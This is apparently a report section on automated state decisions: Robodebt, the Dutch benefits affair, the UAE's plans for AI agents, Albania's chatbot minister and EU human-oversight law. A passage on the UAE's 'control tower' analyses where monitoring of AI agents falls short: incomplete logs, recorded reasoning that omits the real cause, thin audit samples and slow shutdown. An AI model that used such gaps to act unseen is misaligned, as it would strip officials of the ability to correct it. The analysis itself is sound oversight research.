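In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, a senior legal adviser to the government, advised that aspects of income averaging broke social security law. On 19 November the government announced that it would no longer raise debts on averaged income alone, as the Commonwealth Ombudsman later recorded. A class action against the scheme began the same day, but the government already had the Solicitor-General's advice, so the lawsuit was probably not the only reason for the change. In May 2020 the government promised refunds, and the agency then cancelled the outstanding debts.

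When he approved the final settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Federal Court judge Beach (2026) put the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from some 381,000 people, an average of just under A$2,000 each. He also noted many documented cases of deaths connected to a demand for repayment.

In 2021, a first settlement gave victims A$112 million, but their lawyers did not yet know how much officials had known. In *Accountability and justice* (Parliament of Australia, 2022), a Senate committee complained of withheld information and called for a royal commission. A new government set one up after that year's election. The commission published thousands of documents, many of them new to the lawyers. Two claimants then moved to reopen the settlement to allege that officials had known the scheme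 was unlawful or had not cared whether it was.

The resulting settlement provides a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). Eligible claimants can take a fixed sum of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or try to prove a larger loss. The fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, and the first individually assessed payments in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. Some victims will therefore be paid more than eight years after the scheme ended.

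The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total redress at about A$2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had hoped for. About A$1 billion of that is demands the government cancelled before collecting anything, so the cash cost is smaller. No official faces prosecution over the anti-corruption findings. The commission judged that it had too little admissible evidence for a criminal case, because the law bars prosecutors from using key admissions made during its investigation.

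### Three causes of the Dutch affair

The algorithm often blamed for the Dutch affair did cause harm, mainly by influencing which parents officials examined. The repayment rules meant that a check could ruin a family, and the conduct of officials left few parents able to defend themselves.

The Dutch tax authority's benefits office began using its risk-classification model in April 2013. The model scored applications, and staff reviewed some of the high-scoring ones by hand. According to a government letter on 1848.nl, a website that collects parliamentary documents, the office skipped high-scoring applications if nothing in them had changed, if they were already under objection or if staff had recently checked them.

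The people selected for review were often single, poor and without Dutch nationality. In April 2022, nine years after the model was introduced, an analysis found that an indicator based on age and citizen service number had a discriminatory effect, according to a document from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2024). Officials had also used the model's scores for purposes other than choosing files. The accounting firm PwC examined one of these, cooperation with other bodies, and found that it had not directly led officials to correct or stop benefits.

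The repayment rules did more of the damage than the biased model. The Joop opinion piece *Waarom dit geen compensatie is, maar onvolledig rechtsherstel* describes how the office reclaimed the entire benefit when parents made a small mistake. A parent who had received €10,000 and could not prove that she had paid the last €500 of her own share might owe the full €10,000. Under this rule, an unbiased model would still have ruined families, though different ones. If repayments had been proportionate, the biased model would still have been unjust, but most of the families it singled out could have managed the repayment.

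Parliament's second inquiry reached a compatible view. In its first conclusion, the lower house's report *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", Tweede Kamer, 2024) blames wrong choices in designing, applying and amending legislation.

Officials made the rules even harsher. According to Joop, they treated parents as fraudsters without evidence and stopped payments without proper investigation, and objecting was almost useless. De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat* recounts one mother's case from a court judgment. The office reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 over eight benefit years, some of it rightly. It also deducted the debts from her housing and healthcare benefits. A seizure of her wages from 2017 to 2022 left her €1,359 of a gross monthly salary of about €3,718. She said she lost her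 home twice, which the state did not dispute.

### Who warned the Dutch government

In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer in the benefits office, advised in an internal memo that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. That year the National Ombudsman recommended compensation for more than 200 families whose benefits the office had stopped abruptly, but the office did not follow this recommendation either. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL kept investigating, and the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten pressed ministers for documents.

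The Dutch courts were slower to act than Australia's. The Council of State, the highest court for such cases, upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. Parliament had passed the laws behind the policy. When he presented the report of the second inquiry, which he chaired, Van Nispen (2024) said that all three branches of the state had been blind.

The first inquiry reported in December 2020 that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned the following month and wrote of a "deep sense of shame" in a response that the Tweede Kamer later quoted.

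### Compensation that creates new errors

About 69,000 people applied for compensation, and the government recognised just over 43,000 of them as victims. Each receives at least €30,000. Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026), a government announcement from February, reported that every parent had received the result of a full assessment but that about 7,400 had objections pending.

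For many parents, the standard amount did not cover everything they had lost, such as a house or a job. By March 2026 about 19,000 had claimed for further damage and 3,300 had received it, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). Some 9,000 were waiting for a committee that assesses actual losses individually and would have needed another fifteen years to reach them all. The government asked them to choose a faster route with fixed amounts for each type of loss. Six months later, one of these routes was completing about 300 cases a month but needed to complete at least 675 to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026). Palmen, who had written the 2017 memo, was the minister who had to speed it up.

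The government was still changing the compensation rules that autumn. An October bill set clearer steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities, according to *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken* (Enneking, 2026). On 25 November a court in The Hague ruled that the state was also liable to the three children of the mother whose wages it had seized, although the court considered the family an exceptional case. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), in *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, questioned the government about the ruling eight days later.

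In its rush to help, the finance ministry also wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to seven people closely involved in the assessments who spoke to the newspaper NRC (Hart van Nederland, *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen*, 2026). If they are right, nearly half of the recognised victims did not qualify. Senior officials and politicians had ignored internal warnings, and help for the real victims took longer as a result. The ministry is not asking for the money back.

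No algorithm caused those errors. The ministry was under pressure to be generous and overlooked warnings, much as the benefits office had when it was under pressure to be strict.

### Where control failed

Neither government lost the legal power to stop its program. Australian ministers could have ended Robodebt at any time, and when they did, an announcement was enough. But the process for reporting errors and correcting the rule behind them failed. Cabinet did not know about the averaging, the Ombudsman relied on officials who deceived him, and the tribunal could correct only one debt at a time. The officials who knew most had good reasons to keep quiet, since the government had already budgeted for the savings. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the royal commissioner, Catherine Holmes, wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the lack of a legal basis.

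Automation made the same mistake far more common. Officers handling 20,000 files a year would have completed fewer than 90,000 in the time Robodebt ran. Automation also made it easier to shift the burden of proof. A department that sends letters automatically leaves recipients most of the work its officers would otherwise have to do to establish each debt, even when the accusation is weak.

Robodebt is good evidence for part of claim 3. It shows that a state can let a formula decide who owes it money, with nobody in practice examining the case, and continue for years after its own lawyers have objected. Nobody involved needed to believe in AI or want machines to govern. But people chose the formula, concealed it and defended it, and the software had no aims and gained no influence. If anyone gained power over recipients, it was the ministers and managers who used the system. The Dutch affair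 is weaker evidence because officials made many of the worst decisions themselves.

More capable software could make such errors either rarer or harder to find. A better system might have recognised that someone stopped working in December, which averaging could not do. But averaging was so simple that Whiteford could identify the flaw from outside government and lawyers could compare the formula with the statute. Nobody can read a machine-learning model in that way. The discriminatory effect of the Dutch indicator took years to establish, and that model was modest by the standards of 2026.

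The royal commission recommended that agencies publish their algorithms for expert scrutiny, tell people when a decision is automated and give them a clear way to seek review. It also proposed a body to audit automated decisions and a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman. A duty of human review, which European law imposes in some cases, would help only if the reviewer looked beyond the averaged figure. The legal scholar Terry Carney argued in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the structural reasons why governments build such schemes. The second Dutch inquiry concluded that a similar scandal could happen again tomorrow, and Stultiens (2024) reminded the prime minister of this in *Het voorkomen van een volgend toeslagenschandaal*.

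### Why people could still stop it

Both cases count against claim 4, because the governments ended the practices and returned money. They are an easy test, however, since a department can stop demanding debts overnight without depriving anyone of income. If the software had instead calculated everyone's weekly benefit, switching it off would have left people without income unless the department still had staff who could calculate the payments. Ending a practice is also much easier than repairing its effects. Compensation cannot undo a childhood spent in poverty or the death of someone who had received a demand, so the harm to some families is permanent.

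The correction came mostly from people whom the agencies did not control: tribunal members, claimants' lawyers, reporters, opposition MPs and, in Australia, voters who changed the government. It took years, and some of the institutions involved failed at first. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI will weaken all of these checks at once. Robodebt and the Dutch affair cannot test that fear, because people who were free to disagree with the state still ran the courts, newspapers and elections in both countries.

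The two scandals also cannot show how often correction succeeds, since both are well known because someone exposed them. Another agency may still be wrongly refusing a small allowance to people who never appeal, and it would not appear in any inquiry.

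## AI agents in the UAE's government and Albania's AI minister

A government that uses AI agents hands over more of the work than Australia did with Robodebt's fixed formula, because an agent chooses its own steps. In the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026), a working group of officials from several governments warned that such systems' abilities are growing faster than the arrangements for governing them. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) nevertheless plans to move half of its federal government to agents by spring 2028. Albania formally went further by making a chatbot a minister, but a year later the chatbot still had no clear role in the contracts it was supposed to clean up.

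### The plan for half the federal government

On 23 April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and the ruler of Dubai, announced that AI agents would deliver half of government services within two years. In a post quoted in The National's *Half of UAE government services to be powered by AI*, he wrote that AI "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time" and would become the government's "executive partner". The government would judge performance partly by how fast departments adopted AI. That gives managers a reason to automate a task whether or not an agent does it well, much as the savings already in the Australian budget gave officials a reason to continue Robodebt.

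In May the Cabinet approved a framework for the change and a programme to train 80,000 federal employees, from ministers to junior staff. Two days after announcing the training, the government launched its first agents, in four areas. According to The National, the procurement agents support the teams that buy goods and services, and the tax-auditing agent improves data checking. The customer service agent finds information for staff who answer the public, and the technical support agent manages IT services and helps technicians fix faults. Most of this work assists officials, and The National's descriptions give no indication that any agent sets tax bills or awards contracts.

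The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November, together with FedAI, a shared platform on which ministries can build and run agents. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reports that the government announced FedAI's first 17 partners two days later. *UAE Enlists 17 AI Partners to Run Half Its Government* (Faisal, 2026) lists Microsoft, IBM, Oracle and Google Cloud among them. The strategy aims to keep at least 90% of the agents and models on secure government infrastructure. This should protect the state's data and make it harder for a foreign company to cut off a service, but ministries that use commercial models will still depend on their suppliers for new versions and repairs.

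From March 2027, residents will also be able to use Mira, an AI assistant that takes requests in ordinary language. The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026) reported that Mira would focus at first on work permits, passports, health care and education.

The UAE's example suggests governments may compete to automate even routine services such as passports, where delays do a country little harm. Sheikh Mohammed wants the "fastest" government, and Manish Ranjan of the research firm IDC expects other Gulf states to feel they must match the plan, according to Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*.

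### What "half" could mean

In April the UAE promised that agents would deliver half of all services, but by November the target was worded more loosely. WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), a report by the state news agency, describes a transition to "models supported by Agentic AI" across 50% of operations, services and procedures. That wording could cover an official who uses an agent to search old files before deciding a case. The National called the technology "assistive AI" in its report of the same Cabinet meeting, though this may only be a different translation of the Arabic.

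Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of Reem Finance, told Computer Weekly that the 50% target was achievable if it meant AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones. He thought problems of trust and accountability still held back fully autonomous decisions in complex areas. Ranjan considered the UAE's computing infrastructure strong and expected redesigning procedures to be the hardest part, taking several years.

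Even an agreed definition of "autonomous" would leave open what the government is taking half of. Suppose an agency runs four services.

| Service | Cases a year | What the agent does | Decisions no official reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passport renewals | 900,000 | Approves 95% and passes the rest to officials | 855,000 |
| Tax audits | 20,000 | Selects companies for inspectors to examine | 0 |
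| Permit appeals | 10,000 | Nothing | 0 |
| Public contracts | 2,000 | Ranks the bids for an official | 0 |

The agency could truthfully report that agents support 75% of its services, that they make final decisions in 25% of them, or that they decide 92% of its cases. A government could therefore reach 50% while delegating very little, or delegate most of its decisions and still be far below 50%.

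The strategy also aims to improve the quality and accuracy of government outputs by 90%. If one output in ten now contains an error, cutting errors by 90% would leave one in a hundred. But accuracy could not rise by 90%, because it would already be 90% and cannot exceed 100%. WAM gives neither a starting figure nor a method of counting, and without them nobody could tell in 2028 whether the government had met the target.

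The government has so far announced targets, partners and training places, but no results. To judge the first agents, outsiders would need to know how many cases the agents handled, how often officials overruled them and how many mistakes auditors found. The experts in Computer Weekly were assessing a plan, and the government's partners have a commercial interest in the plan's success.

### Which services the agents may touch

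Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, explained the choice of 50% at a World Economic Forum meeting in Dubai. Officials had mapped all government services and found that about 70% could tolerate some use of AI, according to Gulf News' *Every federal AI agent will be monitored*. Al Olama said the government was "not even looking at" the other 30%, where the risk of a mistake was higher than it would accept.

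To reach 50%, the government must therefore move about five-sevenths of the services it considers suitable. That leaves less room than the two percentages suggest, because some of those services may be suitable for an agent that prepares cases but not for one that decides them. A department that fell behind schedule would be tempted to reclassify risky services as safe unless someone outside it controlled the classification.

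Al Olama called any effect on a person's livelihood "a red line" for agents, one that Robodebt would clearly have crossed. He said the government has more tolerance for autonomous decisions in other services, such as some document renewals.

Work permits are harder to classify. Most workers in the UAE are foreigners, and one who loses a work permit can lose both job and home. The government follows its livelihood rule if Mira only fills in the application and an official decides it, but breaks the rule if an agent also refuses applications. The government could solve this by letting agents approve permits but sending every refusal to an official. Agents would sometimes approve people who did not qualify, but a person would consider every refusal before anyone lost a job.

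Tax auditing raises the same difficulty at an earlier stage. Like the Dutch benefits model, which only selected files, an agent that picks companies for inspection doesn't take anyone's money, but frequent inspections can be a heavy burden on a small business.

### What the control tower records

Every agent in the federal government must connect to what Al Olama calls a "control tower", which logs the agent's actions and the reasoning behind them. AI systems and people continuously audit the agents to check that they stay within their authority. Al Olama compared the agents' permissions to those in a bank, where different employees can approve different transactions and one person checks what another has prepared.

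If a log is complete, an auditor can reconstruct which records the agent opened, what it did with them and in what order. If she finds a fault, she can search for every other case that has it. This would be a considerable improvement on the separate appeals against Robodebt debts.

Logs are much less useful for finding out whether a decision was right. A perfect log of Robodebt would have contained hundreds of thousands of correct divisions by 26, but the mistake was using the average at all. To find that mistake, an auditor needs to know the law and the circumstances of the person affected. A model's recorded reasoning may not help either, because it can leave out whatever determined the result. A log may also be incomplete. Even OpenAI, which has far more experience with agents than most ministries, had gaps in its monitoring.

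How human and AI auditors divide the work also matters, but Gulf News does not report it. If agents made a million decisions a month and a person needed ten minutes to check each one, checking a random 1% would take about ten full-time auditors, and checking all of them would take more than a thousand. The 1% sample would almost certainly reveal a fault that affected one decision in a thousand, but if a fault affected only fifty people that month, the chance of catching even one of their cases would be about 40%. An AI auditor could read every log, but it might make the same mistakes as the agents if it ran on the same model.

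Someone must also be able to stop an agent when an auditor finds a fault. Al Olama said that the institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm to citizens, but it is less clear who may stop the agent while it is still working. A ministry may hesitate to switch off an agent it needs to meet its adoption target, and the control tower's staff may see the fault first but lack the authority to act.

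Yalda Aoukar, an investor on the same panel, asked what happens when an agent decides faster than a person can intervene. In September, OpenAI's staff needed two and a half hours to end a run by hand. In that time, an agent that renewed twenty documents a minute would complete 3,000. Most wrong renewals can be corrected later, but payments to people who then leave the country are harder to recover.

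Ending Robodebt took pressure from outside the department. The UAE has no political parties, and its Federal National Council advises the government but cannot overrule it. The control tower, which belongs to the government whose agents it monitors, would therefore have to catch more of the mistakes itself.

### A chatbot in the cabinet

Diella began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online portal for public services. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, presented it as a member of his new cabinet. According to a Reuters report in The Express Tribune (2025), Diella would "manage and award" all public tenders, the competitions in which companies bid for government contracts. Rama promised tenders "100% free of corruption". Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and corruption in public contracts is one of the main obstacles.

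Parliament approved the cabinet a week later. The government played a recorded speech by the avatar, a woman in traditional dress, on two large screens. Opposition members banged their fists and shouted, and the speaker suspended the debate after 25 minutes, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

Rama described a much smaller role for Diella than the first reports had. He said the government was delegating only fast data processing to Diella, not final decisions, according to El País' *Albania, el laboratorio de Europa en el que la IA combate*. Diella has no ministry building, staff or budget of its own. The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

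Legal responsibility for Diella's decisions remains unresolved. Rama has said that his office is responsible for creating and operating Diella, according to DESIblitz, but that does not settle who would answer for a particular contract. The government has never designated a specific person to do so, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The opposition Democratic Party asked whether the police would arrest the programmer if Diella made a mistake or helped a fraud, and took the issue to the Constitutional Court. This matters little while Diella awards no contracts. If it did, a company that lost unfairly would need to know whose decision to challenge. The UAE has a clearer rule, which makes the deploying institution responsible.

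The avatar's identity affects its functions even less than its title does. Its face and voice come from the actor Anila Bisha, who is suing the government. *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026) reports that she says she licensed them for one year and only for the chatbot. The government rejects the claim. If Bisha won and the face disappeared, the software could still do everything it does now.

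### Diella's work a year later

In February 2026 Diella was still technically a chatbot, and the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu there was no public evidence that it made autonomous decisions. That month the World Governments Summit in Dubai gave Diella an award for forward-looking government innovation, choosing it from more than 1,500 entries.

By September, a year after the appointment, the AI minister's role in tenders was still unclear. Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was "still in development" and that its technical specifications had only just been finished, according to ABC Color. Delina Ibrahimaj, the minister for the economy and innovation, also described AI in procurement as still to come, giving autumn of the following year as the goal in the Media and Information Agency's government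 announcement *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

Diella does more as a chatbot than as a minister. Version 4.0 lets people describe what they need in ordinary language, then opens the right service and guides them until the document is ready. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* gives the government's figures, from a video message by the avatar: more than 3 million interactions since January 2025, help with over 160,000 officially sealed documents, and about 20,000 interactions a day with the new version. If these figures are right, Diella has saved many people time. But helping people request certificates doesn't change the rules about who may have them. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana, called Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

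Some experts consider it too early to judge Diella. Andi Hoxhaj, a legal scholar at King's College London, told El País before the end of its first year that it should be judged by its intended purpose, which is to detect irregularities among bidders and determine whether they meet the requirements. His objection is fair, since the technology might still work, but it does not support the original announcement, which described a minister already in charge of tenders.

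### The investigation of the agency behind it

In December 2025 a court placed senior AKSHI officials under house arrest. Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors accuse the agency's director and deputy director of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for bribes, including cash hidden in wine boxes. The authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in property, vehicles and money.

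None of the accused had been indicted by mid-August 2026, according to IntelliNews, which drew on an investigation by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. In September ABC Color reported no sign that anyone had used the Diella platform for wrongdoing. The director has since left the agency and must report regularly to the prosecutors, whose investigation continues, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears before SPAK*.

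The allegations, if true, show that an impartial program might achieve little. Prosecutors suspect that the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped in 2025 and threatened with death to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. A program that scored every bid fairly would not detect such a threat, because its data would show only that the appeals had stopped. Officials can also write the requirements so that only one company meets them. If a tender requires bidders to have built a similar system for an Albanian ministry, and only one firm has, a program that applies the rules correctly will choose that firm.

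A system that processed every tender could even make corruption easier to organise, because a group that now has to bribe an official for each contract might need to bribe only the person who sets the scoring rules. Jorida Tabaku, an opposition member of parliament, similarly told El País that AI run by a system without integrity could become a black box that centralises power. Publishing the scoring rules and the reasons for each award would reduce this danger. The government has promised that Diella's decisions will be auditable, but by August it had not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

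### Counting decisions instead of titles

Diella holds a higher office than any AI agent in the UAE, but its appointment did not transfer any identifiable decision from a person to a machine. An official title is therefore poor evidence that AI has gained power. The number and kind of decisions that take effect without human review are better evidence.

The scale of a delegation depends on more than the number of decisions. The computers that issued Dutch traffic fines in the 1990s made more decisions than anything the UAE has reported so far, but they applied fixed rules, and a programmer could predict every result. An agent that interprets a vague condition such as "sufficient funds" exercises some of the discretion that an official used to have, even if it handles only a few hundred cases. A thousand unreviewed refusals of work permits would also be a more serious transfer of power than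 a million unreviewed passport renewals, because each refusal has a greater effect on the person.

The count should also include cases that software removes before an official sees them. If Diella one day checks whether bidders meet the requirements, as Hoxhaj expects, it could exclude a company at the first stage. A human minister might still sign every contract, and the government could truthfully say that people make all the final decisions, even though nobody had looked at the excluded bid. The UAE's tax-auditing agent could have a similar effect if inspectors examined only the companies it selected.

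The UAE is well placed to publish such figures, because the control tower already collects much of the information. For each service, the government could report how many decisions agents completed alone, how many of those refused or penalised someone, and how many were later reversed by officials. It would need a separate figure for the time officials spend on the cases they review. An official who approves 500 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and European rules that require human oversight have to account for reviewers with so little time.

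## European rules that require human oversight

The usual answer to claim 3 is that software may prepare a decision but a person will make it. Two European Union laws require this kind of human involvement in some cases. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions made entirely by software. The AI Act of 2024 requires that people be able to supervise certain AI systems. Both laws rely on officials to notice a machine's mistakes and feel free to reject them.

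### Decisions that no person makes

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. This covers decisions made by simple software too. If a European government ran a scheme like Robodebt and no official examined the debts, the article would apply even though the software used only an averaging formula.

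Article 22 has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person or the person explicitly consents. In both cases the person can demand human intervention, give their own view and contest the outcome. The third exception, which matters most for public administration, applies when EU or national law authorises automated decisions. Such a law must include suitable safeguards, but Article 22 does not require these to include human review.

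National laws differ in how much they permit. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act lets an agency fully automate a decision if a legal rule allows it and the decision involves no discretion, so people still decide cases that call for an official's judgement. Dutch law allows automated decisions that are necessary for a public task, unless they involve profiling (using personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person). Camera-issued traffic fines fit both rules. Article 22 therefore leaves parliaments free to automate routine decisions.

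The EU Court of Justice widened the article's scope in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, the company described its method only in general terms and withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that the lender had made the decision.

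If the Court had accepted this, Article 22 might have covered neither company. SCHUFA produced the score automatically but made no decision, while the lender made the decision but could point to an employee who had taken part. The Court instead ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. It also treated Article 22 as a general prohibition, so people do not have to invoke it first.

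The reasoning could apply well beyond credit. If a central office scores benefit applicants for fraud risk and local offices refuse nearly everyone with a high score, the scoring could count as the decision, even though an official signs each refusal. But the Court set no threshold for "draws strongly", and it is less clear how the ruling applies when the scorer and the official work for the same agency. A score that only selects files for inspection, as the Dutch benefits model did, may also not have a "similarly significant" effect.

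Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, an agency cannot avoid Article 22 simply by having an official approve every result. The official must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. Otherwise, the decision still counts as solely automated. It is difficult for someone who sees only the signed letter to prove that the official approved the result without reviewing it.

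### What the AI Act requires of an overseer

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists the sensitive uses. For public authorities, they include deciding who is eligible for essential benefits and granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them. The list also covers various police uses, systems that help examine applications for asylum, visas and residence permits, and systems that help judges research and interpret the law.

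The list of high-risk uses leaves out much of public administration, including ordinary tax audits, public contracts and building permits. Most agents like the UAE's tax auditor would therefore escape the oversight duty in an EU country, as would a program that ranked bids for public contracts. A recital in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, warns that biased tools for assessing permit applications can effectively shut some groups out of public services. The amendment lets developers and users of such tools process sensitive personal data to look for bias, under strict conditions, but it does not make the tools high-risk.

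The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. It would therefore probably not have covered Robodebt's formula, even though the formula did far more damage than many machine-learning systems have.

For high-risk systems, the basic duty falls on the developer. Under *Article 14*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it behaves abnormally, and interpret its output correctly. She must also be able to disregard or reverse a result, decide not to use the system, and stop it safely. The article also requires that the overseer can remain aware of automation bias, but a warning on the screen might meet that requirement without helping her resist the bias.

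A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people by their face or another biometric feature. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, contains an exemption for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match could lead to an arrest or a deportation. The exemption applies where the law considers a second check disproportionate.

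None of these duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the amendment moved that date to 2 December 2027. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the duties start on 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, lawmakers postponed the duties because delays in writing technical standards and setting up the national bodies that check compliance had made the burden on companies heavier than expected.

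Public authorities can have even longer to comply. Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum. A benefits agency that introduced a system in November 2027 could therefore use it for almost three years before Article 14 applied. This gives governments that want to automate quickly a reason to do so before the duties start. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the amendment also clarified which systems qualify for this grace period.

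### Do officials follow the machine?

Three experiments in the Netherlands tested whether people give a machine's advice more weight than a person's. Participants received a prediction of how well teachers would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some learned that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Automation bias would lead the first group to follow the prediction more often.

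It did not in either the first experiment, with 605 participants, or the second, with 904. The second experiment also varied the teachers' ethnic background, and participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This "selective adherence" was about as strong for the human expert's advice as for the algorithm's.

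The 1,345 civil servants in the third experiment also gave the algorithm no more weight than they gave the expert, but they showed no selective adherence. The researchers suggested that the childcare benefits affair, which had recently dominated Dutch politics, had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because there was no comparable group of civil servants from before the affair. Civil servants may instead judge such cases differently from the public.

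These results weaken the idea that officials defer to software because it is software. They do not show that officials check it well, since participants could have trusted both the algorithm and the expert too much. Even if officials trust both equally, the consequences differ, because an algorithm used in fifty offices repeats the same mistake in all of them, while fifty human advisers make different mistakes.

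Police officers also followed advice selectively. *‘Just like I thought’* describes an experiment in which Dutch officers used a realistic mock-up of a crime prediction system. They trusted its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explaining the recommendations made no difference. An experienced officer may therefore reject bad advice that a novice would accept. But a prejudiced officer will tend to accept advice that confirms the prejudice and reject advice that would have corrected it, so some of the officer's errors remain even when human oversight removes some of the system's.

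### Language models and agents

None of these experiments used a language model or an agent, so the results may not carry over to such systems. Participants in the teacher experiments could see the contradictory evidence, but an agent that prepares a benefits case selects which documents to open and what to put in the summary. The official may therefore never see a payslip that would change the outcome.

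The finding about explanations will probably also be out of date soon. The police officers received explanations prepared in advance, whereas a language model can answer an official's objection with a new argument, which could help her find a mistake or lead her to drop a justified doubt. An official might soon stop reading the objections if every case came with a long list in which the decisive ones were buried among minor ones, as in the test by Kirgis and colleagues.

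OpenAI's researchers often intervened in their agents' longer tasks, so people who work with agents don't always accept what they produce. This gives some reason for optimism about human oversight, but those researchers had chosen the task, understood the subject and wanted the result to be right. A caseworker who receives a stranger's file from an agent knows less about the case and has less to gain from intervening.

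Another problem is that officials find it harder to stay alert as systems improve, while the remaining errors become more unusual. If one recommendation in ten is wrong, an official who reviews 400 a day sees forty errors and learns to look for them. If one in a thousand is wrong, she sees one error every two and a half days.

### Seventy-two seconds

A reviewer who handles 400 cases in an eight-hour day, with no breaks, has 72 seconds for each. That may be enough time to spot a wrong name or a missing form, but not to phone an employer or compare a year of payslips with the agency's records. If a proper check takes ten minutes, a reviewer can do 48 a day, and the agency would need nine reviewers instead of one, which may cancel much of the saving from automation.

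The agency could reserve most of her time for difficult cases. If she spends 30 seconds on each of 350 simple cases, she has about six minutes for each of the other 50. This is sensible as long as someone can tell which cases are difficult. If the same software sorts them, a case it gets wrong could easily end up among the simple ones.

Disagreeing also takes more work than agreeing, which gives even a reviewer with no bias towards machines a reason to approve. Approval may take one click, while rejecting the recommendation might require a written justification. If that takes fifteen minutes, every disagreement uses the time allotted to more than twelve other cases.

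Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has found similar pressure in practice. He told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (reproduced by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

### Four conditions for real oversight

A reviewer needs enough time to check a case, information from outside the system, the competence to judge it, and the authority to reject the system's result. The two laws provide for these conditions unevenly.

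| Condition | GDPR, Article 22 and its guidelines | AI Act, for high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | No minimum, though overseers must have "necessary support" |
| Information | Reviewer should consider all relevant data | Overseer must be able to interpret the output and notice anomalies |
| Competence | Expected of the reviewer | Required, along with training |
| Authority to refuse | Expected of the reviewer | Required, along with the technical means to override |

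The clearest gap is that neither law sets a minimum time for reviewing a case. An agency could give a trained official an override button and 400 cases in an eight-hour day, or 72 seconds per case, without breaching a numerical limit. A court could still find that 72 seconds made the review meaningless, but probably only after someone had challenged a decision.

A subtler weakness of the AI Act is that it concentrates on understanding the system rather than on having the information needed to judge a case. An official could have understood Robodebt's formula perfectly and still have needed a person's payslips to see that the debt was wrong. The GDPR guidelines are better on this point because they focus on the case itself.

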